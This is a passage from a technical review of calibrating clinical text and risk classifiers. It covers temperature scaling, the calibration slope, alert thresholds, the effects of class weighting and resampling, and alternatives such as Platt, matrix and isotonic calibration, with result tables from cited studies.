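This can easily happen to an accurate model with a small calibration set. A model that is right 98% of the time has a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, chance of making no errors on 100 cases. The table gives the chance for other accuracies and sizes:

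| Accuracy | 50 cases | 100 cases | 200 cases | 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 98% | 36% | 13% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 61% | 37% | 13% | 0.7% |

Software usually returns the lowest temperature in its search range instead of reporting a failure. In Berta and colleagues' search, that limit is about one ten-millionth, at which even a logit gap of 0.01 gives a confidence that a computer would normally store as exactly 1.

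The damage would barely show in ECE. On new notes, the 98%-accurate model would have an ECE of only 0.02, the upper limit given in section four, even though its confidence would be useless for finding errors and its NLL would be very large.

A few errors are enough to prevent the collapse but not to estimate $T$ accurately, which depends more on the number of errors in the calibration set than on its size. Suppose the model has a gap of 4 on every note, and its confidence of 0.982 is almost exactly right. If it makes two errors on 100 calibration notes, as expected, the fitted temperature is 1.03. With one error it would be 0.87, and with four it would be 1.26. The probability of one error is 27% and the probability of four or more is 14%, so a developer could easily make a well-calibrated model worse.

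Mattei and Loureiro suggest two remedies. The first is to require $T \geq 1$, so that scaling can never raise confidence. If the calibration set contains no errors, this constraint leaves the model unchanged, which is a sensible default when the data contain no evidence of overconfidence. But the constraint also prevents scaling from correcting a model that really is underconfident.

The other remedy is a form of Laplace smoothing, which Berta and colleagues use. After fitting $T$, they mix the scaled probabilities with a uniform distribution $u$ that gives each class $1/K$:

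$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,p_T + \frac{1}{N+1}\,u$$

Here $p_T$ denotes the scaled probabilities and $N$ is the number of calibration cases. With 100 cases and two classes, the highest possible confidence is 0.995. This keeps NLL finite, but if $T$ has already collapsed to zero, every answer gets the same confidence of 0.995. That implies one error in 200 answers when the true rate is one in 50, and a reviewer still cannot tell which answers are doubtful. For a clinical classifier, requiring $T \geq 1$ therefore protects better against a calibration set with no errors, and labelling more notes is better than either remedy. Expectation consistency doesn't help, because matching confidence to an accuracy of 100% also drives $T$ to zero.

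### The calibration slope in medical statistics

Medical statisticians have long used nearly the same calculation to check risk models. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the log-odds of the model's risk, $p$. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* gives the usual form:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)} = \alpha + \beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

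The calibration slope is $\beta$ and the intercept is $\alpha$. A calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 usually indicates overconfidence.

In a two-class task, the log-odds of the predicted risk are the logit for the event minus the logit for no event. Temperature scaling divides that difference by $T$, so it is this regression with slope $\beta = 1/T$ and the intercept fixed at zero. The temperature of 1.82 in the hand-worked case corresponds to a slope of 0.55.

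Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox. Cox used the calibration slope to test whether probabilities were calibrated, and described those with a slope between 0 and 1 as varying "too much". Clinical researchers also use the slope to correct predictions. *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models* notes that it can serve as a shrinkage factor for future predictions, which means multiplying a model's log-odds by the slope.

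A slope of 1 does not prove that a model is calibrated. Suppose a model's log-odds are too high by 1 for every patient. The slope is 1, but only 27% of patients with a predicted risk of 50% have the event, and 8% of those with a predicted risk of 20%. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Use and misuse of the calibration slope*, reviewed 33 validation papers from 2017 and 2018 and found that 17 used the slope as their only measure of calibration.

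Temperature scaling fixes the intercept at zero, which matters a great deal for rare outcomes. A predicted risk of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.5 at every temperature. The intensive-care encoder in section four predicted a 0.5 risk of death for a group of patients, but only about 19% of them died. No value of $T$ could have corrected that error.

Low risks can also become too high. At $T = 2$, a predicted risk of 0.02 becomes 0.125. If most patients have low predicted risks, a temperature chosen to correct overconfidence in the high-risk patients could push the average predicted risk far above the event rate. Minimising NLL over all patients limits this, but the chosen temperature is a compromise between the two groups. Mattei and Loureiro warn that changing the temperature can shift the overall class proportions in unexpected ways.

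### Results on text classifiers

The most relevant test used a fine-tuned clinical encoder. Yao, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Identification of Eviction Status from Electronic Health Record Notes*, had annotators label 5,271 mentions of eviction in the notes of US veterans. They fine-tuned Bio_ClinicalBERT on 3,163 of these to predict two things about each mention: whether an eviction had happened, was pending and so on (six classes), and when it applied (five classes). They fitted $T$ by minimising NLL on a validation set. The table sets their results beside those of Guo and colleagues, who introduced the method to deep learning, and Desai and Durrett, whose study of BERT section three described:

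| Study | Model | Task | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 110-layer image network | Photographs, 100 classes | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| | Word-averaging network | Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| | Word-averaging network | Reuters news, 8 topics | 0.85% | 0.91% |
| Desai and Durrett | BERT | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.54% | 1.14% |
| Yao and colleagues | Bio_ClinicalBERT | Whether evicted, 6 classes | 16.6% | 3.0% |
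| | Bio_ClinicalBERT | When evicted, 5 classes | 16.6% | 5.1% |

After temperature scaling, Yao and colleagues' encoder was about as well calibrated as a logistic regression on the same two tasks. The regression had ECEs of 2.6% and 4.7% without scaling. The encoder was also far more accurate on the validation data, at 77% and 82% compared with 53% and 59% for the regression. Scaling reduced ECE on both tasks for all seven other encoder versions they tested.

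Yao and colleagues do not state whether they computed ECE on the test set or on the validation set used to fit $T$, though with one parameter and about 1,000 mentions in each set, the choice should make little difference. A larger concern is that some classes were very rare, with 62 mentions in one and 91 in another, so errors on them would barely affect an ECE averaged over all mentions.

Guo and colleagues' results are now mainly of historical interest because their text classifiers had no language-model pretraining, but they show where to expect gains. Their image network improved most. Scaling removed only half the calibration error on the newsgroup posts, and chance would explain only about one percentage point of the rest. The Reuters model had almost no calibration error before scaling, and the small increase afterward is well within the noise expected from a test set of 2,189 documents.

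They also tried vector scaling, which multiplies each class's logit by its own factor, and found that the fitted factors were nearly all the same. This suggests that the main fault was the overall size of the logits. Berta and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple case. If the cases in each of two classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, multiplying a linear classifier's weights by one number can make it perfectly calibrated without reducing its ability to tell the classes apart. Real classifiers don't meet these conditions, and Mattei and Loureiro call it an open question why temperature scaling works as well as it does.

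BERT needed only a mild correction on SNLI, with a temperature of 1.20. On SWAG, another of Desai and Durrett's tasks, the model chooses the best continuation of a sentence. BERT's ECE there falls from 2.49% to 0.85%, but the reported temperature of 0.99 would change any confidence by less than half a percentage point, too little to explain that drop. The mismatch may arise because the ECEs are averages over five training runs while the temperature comes from only one.

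Temperature scaling can also increase ECE. Desai and Durrett trained a second set of models with label smoothing, which gives some of the target probability to the wrong classes so that the model is never trained to be certain. On test data from the same source as the training data, scaling raised these models' ECE on all three tasks. For BERT on SNLI, it rose from 7.12% to 8.37%.

### Temperatures below 1

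Some clinical models are underconfident. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that a classifier of clinical summaries was heavily underconfident, with an ECE of 0.239. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*, the study in section one that fitted $T$ on its test patients, found a temperature of 0.26, which multiplies the logits by almost four and raises a confidence of 0.70 to 0.96. The model had been trained with focal loss, which reduces the incentive to enlarge the logits. Scaling lowered its Brier score from 0.076 to 0.030.

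Requiring $T \geq 1$ would have left both models uncorrected. The restriction therefore makes sense when the calibration set has few errors, but not when it has many and they clearly show that the model is underconfident.

Some models need hardly any correction. *INTERVenE* (2026), which predicts events such as severe hypoglycaemia from sequences of medical events instead of notes, fits a separate temperature for each of six outcomes. The temperatures lie between 0.87 and 1.04, and scaling reduced the average ECE only from 0.016 to 0.013.

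### Medical exam questions in English and Arabic

Generative models answering medical questions can need much higher temperatures. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two open models with about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Jais, a model adapted for Arabic. The questions were 2,816 in English and 4,927 in Arabic, all multiple choice. Mariya took the probability each model gave to each answer letter, fitted $T$ on a random half of the questions and measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. The last column of the table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones by the gap between the top two options:

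| Model and language | Accuracy | Fitted T | Raw ECE | Scaled ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 8.7 | 0.388 | 0.068 | 0.734 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 10.9 | 0.487 | 0.035 | 0.646 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 3.4 | 0.244 | 0.042 | 0.600 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 5.7 | 0.308 | 0.042 | 0.579 |

Scaling with a single temperature removed between 82% and 93% of the calibration error. Qwen needed the highest temperatures because its raw probabilities were extreme. Its confidence was above 0.99 on 69% of the English questions, but it got only 66% of those right. A temperature of 8.7 lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.39 if the other three options share the remaining probability equally.

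The study tests multiple-choice answering by general-purpose models, not a classifier fine-tuned on clinical notes, so its temperatures don't show what such a classifier would need. Rasmussen and Qin, who had generative models sort sentences from medical abstracts, found lower temperatures, from 1.25 to 1.67 for BioMistral and from 2.2 to 4.6 for an instruction-tuned model. They measured the effect on only 200 examples, and for BioMistral the smallest reduction in ECE was too small to be reliable. Mariya also cautions against attributing the higher Arabic temperatures to the language, since the two sets of questions differ in subject and difficulty.

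On the Arabic questions, Jais resembles the base-rate model in section two, which had a low ECE but could not distinguish between patients. Jais was only about seven percentage points more accurate than random guessing. After scaling, 98% of its answers in one test half had confidences close to 0.27 or 0.33, roughly how often it was right.

A single temperature also left the highest confidence scores miscalibrated. On one test half of the English questions, Jais's 61 most confident answers had an average confidence of 0.53 after scaling, but 79% of them were right. Lowering the temperature enough to correct those scores would have made the model overconfident on most of the other answers.

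## Why does temperature scaling leave F1 unchanged, and which rankings can move?

Temperature scaling changes a model's probabilities but never the order of the classes within a note. For any two classes $i$ and $j$ and any $T > 0$:

$$z_i > z_j \;\Rightarrow\; z_i/T > z_j/T \;\Rightarrow\; e^{z_i/T} > e^{z_j/T}$$

$$\Rightarrow\; p_i > p_j, \text{ because the softmax divides both by the same sum.}$$

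The most probable class is therefore the same at every temperature. If the software predicts that class, as it does in a two-class task with a cut-off of 0.5, accuracy, precision, recall and F1 also stay the same, because they depend only on the predicted and true labels. Guo and colleagues report test error for 19 combinations of network and dataset, and it was identical before and after scaling in all of them.

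This gives developers a simple test of their code. If accuracy changes after scaling, the software is doing something other than applying one temperature to one model, perhaps averaging several models. According to *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), a study of image classifiers, calibrating each model separately before averaging can alter the combined output. Suppose two models give a patient risks of 0.90 and 0.20. The average is 0.55, so the prediction is "event". If the first model needs a temperature of 2 and the second needs no correction, the risks become 0.75 and 0.20, the average drops to 0.475 and the prediction changes to "no event". Averaging first, then fitting one temperature to the average, avoids this.

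Developers can also average models without meaning to. According to scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* guide, the library's calibration tool by default trains several copies of the model on different parts of the data, calibrates each one and averages their probabilities. The labels then come from these new models. The guide also describes a setting that calibrates an already trained model without retraining it.

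### The order of patients in a two-class task

With two classes, let $d$ be the logit for the event minus the logit for no event. The predicted risk after scaling is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}},$$

which rises with $d$ at every temperature. Patients therefore stay in the same order, and AUROC does not change. Neither does AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* reports both as unchanged at its temperature of 0.26, although the probabilities moved a great deal.

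Scaling also keeps patients in the same order by confidence, because confidence depends only on the size of $d$. If clinicians review the 100 least confident answers, they will review the same 100 notes before and after scaling. But a rule that sends them every answer with confidence below 0.85 will select different notes after scaling. At $T = 2$, an answer needs an original confidence of about 0.97 to stay above 0.85.

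Unlike temperature scaling, isotonic regression, which corrected the intensive-care encoder in section four, can give the same risk to two patients whose original scores differed. According to the scikit-learn documentation, such ties can change AUROC, and they probably explain the small drop in the encoder's AUROC.

A model that predicts several outcomes can have a temperature for each. *INTERVenE* uses 0.866 for its kidney outcome and 1.039 for death. Scaling doesn't change how patients rank on each outcome, but it can change how the outcomes rank for one patient. A patient with a 0.31 risk of the kidney outcome and a 0.30 risk of death would have risks of 0.28 and 0.31 after scaling. This would matter in medical coding if software kept the 15 most probable codes for each note and every code had its own temperature.

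### Three or more classes

With three or more classes, even a single temperature can change which of two patients has the higher confidence:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Note A: (3, 0, 0) | 0.909 | 0.691 |
| Note B: (2, 0, −10) | 0.881 | 0.730 |

Both notes keep their predicted label, but B overtakes A at a temperature of about 1.44. To see why, let $g_k$ be the gap between the top logit and the logit of each other class $k$. Then

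$$\frac{1}{\text{confidence}} = 1 + \sum_k e^{-g_k/T}.$$

Note A has two competing classes, both with logits 3 below the top class. Note B has one competitor 2 below and another 12 below. At a low temperature, confidence depends mostly on the closest competitor, so A ranks higher. At a high temperature, all the gaps count about equally, so B ranks higher because its average gap is 7, compared with 3 for A.

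Raising or lowering the temperature from $T = 1$ can change the order of predictions ranked by confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes and three images, whose confidences at $T = 1$ are 0.450, 0.400 and 0.380. The second image ranks first at $T = 0.3$ and last at $T = 3$.

These changes can affect any AUROC computed across patients, whether it separates right answers from wrong ones or patients with one diagnosis from everyone else. The effect seems to be small in practice. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested three image networks on a task with 100 classes. They compared the accuracy of each network's most confident answers with that of an ideal ranking, which would put every right answer ahead of every wrong one. Temperature scaling lowered ECE for all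 three networks but left the gap from the ideal ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. Rabanser and Papernot also cite earlier studies in which scaling improved the ranking slightly.

*Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) reports that temperature scaling cut ECE by 85% to 95% in three classifiers of cervical cell images, while accuracy, macro-F1 and class-averaged AUROC stayed the same to four decimal places. But accuracy and macro-F1 were mostly above 0.99, so the classes were already separated well enough that small changes in ranking would have little effect on AUROC. AUROC could change more in a less accurate clinical classifier, so its developer should recompute it after scaling.

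### Alert thresholds

F1 can change even with two classes if the cut-off is not 0.5. At $T = 2$, a predicted risk of 0.25 becomes 0.366, so a patient who was below an alert threshold of 0.30 is now above it. Here are 300 patients in three groups whose risks are nearly right after scaling:

| Group | Patients | Had the event | Risk at T = 1 | Risk at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
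| Middle | 100 | 37 | 0.25 | 0.366 |
| High | 100 | 55 | 0.60 | 0.551 |

Before scaling, a threshold of 0.30 flags only the high group, with a precision of 55%, a recall of 47% and an F1 of 0.51. After scaling, the same threshold also flags the middle group, so the ward gets 200 alerts instead of 100. Precision falls to 46%, recall rises to 79% and F1 rises to 0.58.

To keep flagging the same patients, a developer can put the threshold $t$ through the same transformation as the risks:

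$$t' = \frac{t^{1/T}}{t^{1/T} + (1-t)^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 2$, a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.396, which again flags only the high group and gives an F1 of 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 stays the same.

Forgetting to convert the threshold does the most damage when the threshold is low. If NYUTron had needed a temperature of 2, its threshold of 0.07 should have become 0.215. Leaving it at 0.07 would have flagged every patient with an original risk above about 0.006. With a temperature below 1, the same mistake removes alerts. At the intensive-care model's temperature of 0.26, a threshold of 0.30 should become 0.037, and leaving it at 0.30 would remove alerts for patients with original risks between 0.30 and about 0.45.

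Whether to convert the old threshold depends on how the hospital chose it. The NYU team picked 0.07 for its recall on their validation data. A threshold chosen that way, or to produce a manageable number of alerts, is meaningful only for the scores it was tuned on. Converting it keeps the same patients flagged, so the recall and precision already measured still hold.

If 0.30 represents an actual risk, for instance because clinicians weighed the harms and benefits of acting, the hospital should apply 0.30 to the scaled risks. In the table, 37% of the middle group had the event, so a policy of alerting above 30% should have included them. Converting the threshold would still exclude them. Before it switches, the hospital needs to check that staff can handle twice as many alerts.

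A developer can also pick a new threshold to maximize F1. In a two-class task, this maximum is the same before and after scaling, because scaling keeps the patients in the same order and a threshold only splits that ordered list.

### The only linear correction that keeps every label

Temperature scaling belongs to a larger family of corrections that replace the logits $\mathbf{z}$ with $W\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$, where $W$ is a $K \times K$ matrix and $\mathbf{b}$ is a list of $K$ numbers. With a full matrix, each class's new logit can depend on the old logits of all the others. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only member of this family that never changes a predicted label. If the largest entry of $W\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$ is in the same position as the largest entry of $\mathbf{z}$ for every possible $\mathbf{z}$, then

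$$W = \beta I + \mathbf{1}\boldsymbol{\alpha}^{\top}, \qquad \mathbf{b} = \gamma\mathbf{1}, \qquad \beta > 0.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ is any list of $K$ numbers and $\gamma$ is any number. The new logits are $\beta\mathbf{z}$ plus the same amount, $\boldsymbol{\alpha}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + \gamma$, for every class. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the result is temperature scaling with $T = 1/\beta$.

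The proof uses logits that are tied for the top, since a correction that keeps every label must keep those ties as well:

1. If all the logits are zero, the new logits are just $\mathbf{b}$, so all its entries must be equal.
2. Give classes $i$, $j$ and $k$ a logit of 1 and the rest 0, and then lower $j$ to 0. Classes $i$ and $k$ must be tied both times, so the logit of $j$ contributes equally to both. Every column of $W$ therefore has a single value outside the diagonal.
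3. If all the logits are 1, the new ones must all be equal. This is possible only if each diagonal entry exceeds the rest of its column by the same amount, $\beta$.
4. If one class has a logit of 1 and the others 0, that class must still come first, so $\beta$ is positive.

(With two classes, step 2 is unnecessary, because each column has only one entry outside the diagonal.)

The theorem also applies to the intensive-care encoder from section five, which predicted a risk of 0.5 when it should have predicted about 0.19. A correction that is linear in the log-odds has to add a constant to lower 0.5 to 0.19. This moves patients who were just above 0.5 below it and changes their predicted label from "death" to "survival". The order of the patients, and so AUROC, stays the same as long as the slope is positive. A model like this can't be calibrated well without changing some labels at a cut-off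 of 0.5.

Changing the predicted labels can raise or lower the error rate. Guo and colleagues fitted a full matrix to the outputs of their 110-layer image network, and its test error rose from 27.83% to 38.77%. Much of that increase was probably overfitting, since they fitted 10,100 parameters on 5,000 images. On the newsgroup posts, a separate factor and constant for each class lowered the error from 20.06% to 19.89%. That is about 13 fewer errors in 7,528 posts, which could easily be chance.

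The theorem requires labels to stay the same for every possible set of logits, so another linear correction may still leave every label in a particular test set unchanged. It also doesn't cover nonlinear corrections, such as a small network that sets a separate positive temperature for each note. Such a network keeps every label but can reorder patients, even in a two-class task.

### Wrong labels stay wrong

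Temperature scaling changes no labels, so it cannot correct errors. Lower confidence in a wrong "no return" prediction may prompt a physician to check the chart, but the physician must make any correction.

Sharma, Patel and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, show this with a generative model that they prompted instead of fine-tuning. They gave Mistral-7B short descriptions of mouth lesions and asked it to choose between squamous cell carcinoma, mucocele (a harmless cyst) and atrophic glossitis (a smooth, inflamed tongue). The test set has 300 synthetic cases, 100 for each diagnosis, which an oral pathologist reviewed. Temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.13 to 0.05 and left accuracy at 77.7%. The Brier score improved only from 0.349 to 0.318, as expected when more than a fifth of the answers are still wrong. AUROC stayed at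 98.2%, although temperature scaling can change it when there are three classes.

Their own method reached 96.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.036 on the same cases. The language model writes descriptions of each possible diagnosis, a second model measures how closely they resemble the patient's description, and the method shifts probability towards the diagnoses that match best. This can change the predicted label because it adds information that Mistral's original logits did not contain. The result depends heavily on the second model. With BioClinicalBERT as the second model, accuracy was 62.6%, lower than for Mistral's own answers.

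The new method also assigned high probabilities to wrong diagnoses. All 12 of its errors were carcinomas that it labelled as mucoceles, with an average probability of 0.889 for mucocele.

A developer who needs fewer errors therefore needs a better classifier, which temperature scaling can then calibrate. Sharma and colleagues built a simple classifier for published case reports with seven possible diagnoses. It picks the diagnosis whose generated descriptions are most similar to the report. They fitted a temperature on a fifth of the cases, and on the rest the classifier was 96.4% accurate with an ECE of 0.0145, slightly lower than the 0.0166 of their more elaborate method.

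## What can be done when one temperature is not enough?

A single temperature corrects only logits that are too large or too small by the same factor on every note. To find the calibration errors that remain after scaling, a developer can compare predicted risks with outcomes on held-out notes, first for all patients together, then for each class and each range of risk, and then for groups of notes, such as those from one specialty. The right correction depends on where predicted risks and outcomes differ, and every extra parameter needs more labelled notes to fit.

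### Risks that are too high or too low for everyone

Class weighting often causes this error. When an outcome is rare, many developers multiply the loss on every positive case by a number $w$, so that those cases count for more in training. Suppose that among patients with similar notes, a fraction $q$ have the event. If the model gives them all a risk of $p$, its expected loss is

$$-wq\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p).$$

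The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to $p$ is zero, which means $wq/p = (1-q)/(1-p)$, or

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = w \times \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Training therefore pushes the model to report the true odds multiplied by $w$, and its log-odds are too high by $\log w$ for every patient. To balance an outcome that 1% of patients have, a developer would set $w$ to 99:

| True risk | Risk from the weighted model | After scaling with T = 2 | After subtracting log 99 |
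|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 24% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 5% | 84% | 70% | 5% |
| 20% | 96% | 83% | 20% |

The weighted model gives a patient with a true risk of 1% a risk of 50%, which no temperature can change. Subtracting $\log w$ (here 4.6) from the log-odds removes the error exactly, and a developer who has only the probabilities can get the same result from

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p}{p + w(1-p)}.$$

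*Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) tested this correction on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which showed pneumonia. The researchers trained image networks with $w$ set to 1, 9 and 99. Before correction, only the unweighted scores were calibrated. The correction brought the other two sets close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram. The researchers averaged the scores of 80 networks for each image, which probably removed most of the ordinary overconfidence. A single fine-tuned model would usually need its logits shrunk as well.

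With three or more classes and a weight $w_k$ on each, the same reasoning gives probabilities proportional to $w_k q_k$, so the developer subtracts $\log w_k$ from the logit of class $k$.

### Resampling

Some developers balance the training data instead of the loss. They copy positive cases (oversampling), discard negative ones (undersampling), or create artificial positives by interpolating between real ones (SMOTE). In theory, equalizing the class sizes has the same effect as weighting positives in the loss by the ratio of negatives to positives.

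Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested resampling in *Tipping the Balance* by retraining published models with each of the three methods on ten clinical datasets. The datasets covered 605,842 patients, with outcomes that affected between 1.9% and 34.9% of cases. The models used tables of measurements and patient characteristics, not notes. Resampling did not improve discrimination. The typical change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method, while the Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

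The calibration intercepts they report allow a check of the theory. If resampling multiplies the odds by $w$, the intercept should be about $-\log w$:

| Outcome and model | Event rate | Expected intercept | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
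| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

Logistic regression matches the prediction almost perfectly, and so does undersampling with every model. But oversampling barely changed the predicted risks of death in intensive care. The Brier score was 0.034 on the original data, 0.037 after oversampling and 0.155 after undersampling. Boosted trees are flexible enough to fit the copied patients individually, which is probably why the extra copies changed little.

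A fine-tuned language model can fit its training labels too, so class weights may move its risks by less than $\log w$. Subtracting the full $\log w$ would then make the risks too low. The formula also doesn't suit SMOTE. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) applied the equivalent correction to tree models trained with SMOTE, and ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Only isotonic regression repaired the calibration.

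### Platt scaling

Platt scaling estimates the shift from labelled cases instead of assuming it. If $d$ is the logit for the event minus the logit for no event, the corrected risk is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ad+b)}},$$

where the developer chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise NLL on the calibration set. This is the regression from section five with both the slope and the intercept free. A perfectly weighted model with no other fault would need $a = 1$ and $b = -\log w$, and an overconfident one would need a smaller $a$ as well.

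Adding $b$ guarantees that the average predicted risk equals the event rate on the calibration set, which temperature scaling does not. This is because the slope of the NLL with respect to $b$ is the average predicted risk minus the event rate, and the slope is zero at the minimum. The two should also be close on new patients from the same population. After Platt scaling, *MultiCardioNet*, a model of cardiovascular deterioration in intensive care, had an average predicted risk of 36.14% on its test patients, and 36.05% of them had the event.

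*Leveraging machine learning models to forecast pediatric allergic rhinitis exacerbation risk* reports that Platt scaling brought the calibration slope of a class-weighted logistic regression to 0.97. That model does not read clinical notes, but Platt scaling uses only the two-class score, so it can be applied directly to a language model that produces one.

The precision of the estimate of $b$ depends mainly on the number of events. For a rare outcome, the 95% interval for $b$ is roughly $\pm 2/\sqrt{\text{events}}$ at best. With 100 events in the calibration set, a true risk of 1% could be estimated as about 0.8% to 1.2%. With 20 events, it could be estimated as about 0.6% to 1.6%.

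This kind of correction leaves AUROC unchanged but can change predicted labels at a cut-off of 0.5, as section six showed with the intensive-care encoder.

### Whether to weight at all

The simplest remedy is to train without class weights. Zhou, Lokker and colleagues (2026) offer the closest evidence for language models in *Fine-Tuning and Benchmarking Transformer Models for Multiclass Classification of Clinical Research Papers*. They fine-tuned biomedical encoders in 1,890 configurations, half of them with class weights, to classify papers as original studies, reviews, guidelines or nonexperimental papers. The training set had 84,398 original studies but only 2,318 guidelines. Weights inversely proportional to class size would count each guideline 36 times as much as an original study, and could turn a true 2% chance that a paper is a guideline into a predicted 43%.

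The unweighted models did better on every measure except recall and F2, a variant of F1 that favours recall. Their average F1 was 0.903, compared with 0.889 for the weighted ones. The models with the best cross-entropy and the best Brier score were both unweighted. On papers from the same source as the training data, their reliability diagrams were among the closest to the diagonal.

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested extra weight on positives in models that predict 25 clinical conditions from several types of data. The weighting lowered the calibration error for the positive class in 23 conditions but did not meaningfully improve ordinary ECE. The weighted models were also not reliably better at choosing which cases to refer to a clinician.

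Andersen and colleagues point out that lowering the alert threshold raises recall, as weighting does, but without distorting the probabilities. For a model already trained on balanced data, Silva Filho and colleagues replace the threshold of 0.5 with $r/(r+r')$, where $r$ is the ratio of positives to negatives in training and $r'$ is the ratio in use. With equal numbers in training and one positive for every 99 negatives in use, the threshold is 0.99. This corrects the labels but not the scores, so a clinician who reads a score as a risk would still be misled. The CURA models, which Wang and colleagues trained with class weights, may have this problem.

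### Errors that differ between classes

A model can overstate one diagnosis and understate another. Vector scaling gives each class its own factor and constant, so the logit $z_k$ becomes $a_k z_k + b_k$. Matrix scaling uses the full matrix from section six, so the logit for heart failure can also raise or lower the logit for pneumonia. Mattei and Loureiro note that this amounts to training a logistic regression on top of the model's logits, and that Platt scaling is the two-class case.

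Dirichlet calibration has the same form as matrix scaling but uses log-probabilities instead of logits. A note's log-probabilities are its logits with the same amount subtracted from each. This subtraction makes no difference to temperature scaling, but a matrix can turn it into a different shift for each class, so Dirichlet calibration and matrix scaling can give different results.

| Method | What the developer fits | Parameters, 5 classes | Parameters, 50 classes | Can change labels |
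|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One factor for all logits | 1 | 1 | No |
| Vector scaling | A factor and a constant for each class | 10 | 100 | Yes |
| Matrix scaling | A full matrix and a constant for each class | 30 | 2,550 | Yes |
| Dirichlet calibration | The same, on log-probabilities | 30 | 2,550 | Yes |

The matrix methods can easily overfit. In the extreme case, matrix scaling raised the error rate of Guo and colleagues' image network by 11 percentage points. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) penalises the extra parameters so that the correction stays simple when data are scarce, and reports substantial gains over earlier methods of this family. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, also describes a version of this penalty for vector scaling. Mattei and Loureiro are more cautious about the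 earlier work on penalties, and conclude only that a carefully penalised matrix can compete with a single temperature.

When each class gets its own correction, the number of cases per class matters more than the total. *Machine Learning Classification of Cryopathy Syndromes* (2026) applied Platt scaling separately to each of 14 classes in a model of cold-related disorders, which was not a language model. For the largest class, with 144 cases, ECE fell from 0.140 to 0.004. Calibration got worse for ten of the 11 classes with fewer than 40 cases, including cold allergy, with 32 cases, where ECE rose from 0.011 to 0.029. Estimates from so few cases are noisy, but chance alone is unlikely to explain worse results in ten of 11 classes. A developer could fit separate corrections for the common diagnoses and one shared correction for the rare ones.

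In medical coding, each code is a separate yes-or-no decision, so a developer can fit Platt scaling to each common code, with two parameters per code, and doesn't need a matrix.

### Errors that differ between low and high risks

Platt scaling applies one factor and one shift across the whole range of risk. Beta calibration, which *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* used on a statistical model of clinical data, lets the two ends of the range differ. It sets the corrected log-odds to

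$$a\log p + b\log(1-p) + c.$$

When $p$ is near zero, $\log(1-p)$ almost vanishes, so $a$ and $c$ determine the result. When $p$ is near 1, $b$ and $c$ do. If $b = -a$, the formula is Platt scaling. A model whose high risks are exaggerated but whose low risks are about right is a natural candidate for the third parameter. (Dirichlet calibration extends this method to more than two classes.)

Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected risk never falls as the predicted risk rises. The algorithm sorts the calibration patients by predicted risk and merges neighbours wherever the observed event rate falls. Suppose three successive groups of 100 patients have 6, 20 and 13 events. The rate falls from the second group to the third, so the algorithm merges them, and the corrected risks are 6%, 16.5% and 16.5%.

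This flexibility makes isotonic regression prone to overfitting at the extremes. If none of the 40 patients with the lowest scores has the event, they all get a corrected risk of exactly zero, even though 40 patients with a true risk of 7% would have no events about one time in 20. If a later patient who is assigned zero risk has the event, the NLL becomes infinite unless the software keeps the probabilities above zero.

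*Calibrated and explainable multiparametric MRI radiomics* shows why ECE alone is a poor guide to the choice. The model distinguishes active brain tumour from the effects of treatment on MRI scans:

| | AUROC | ECE | Brier | NLL |
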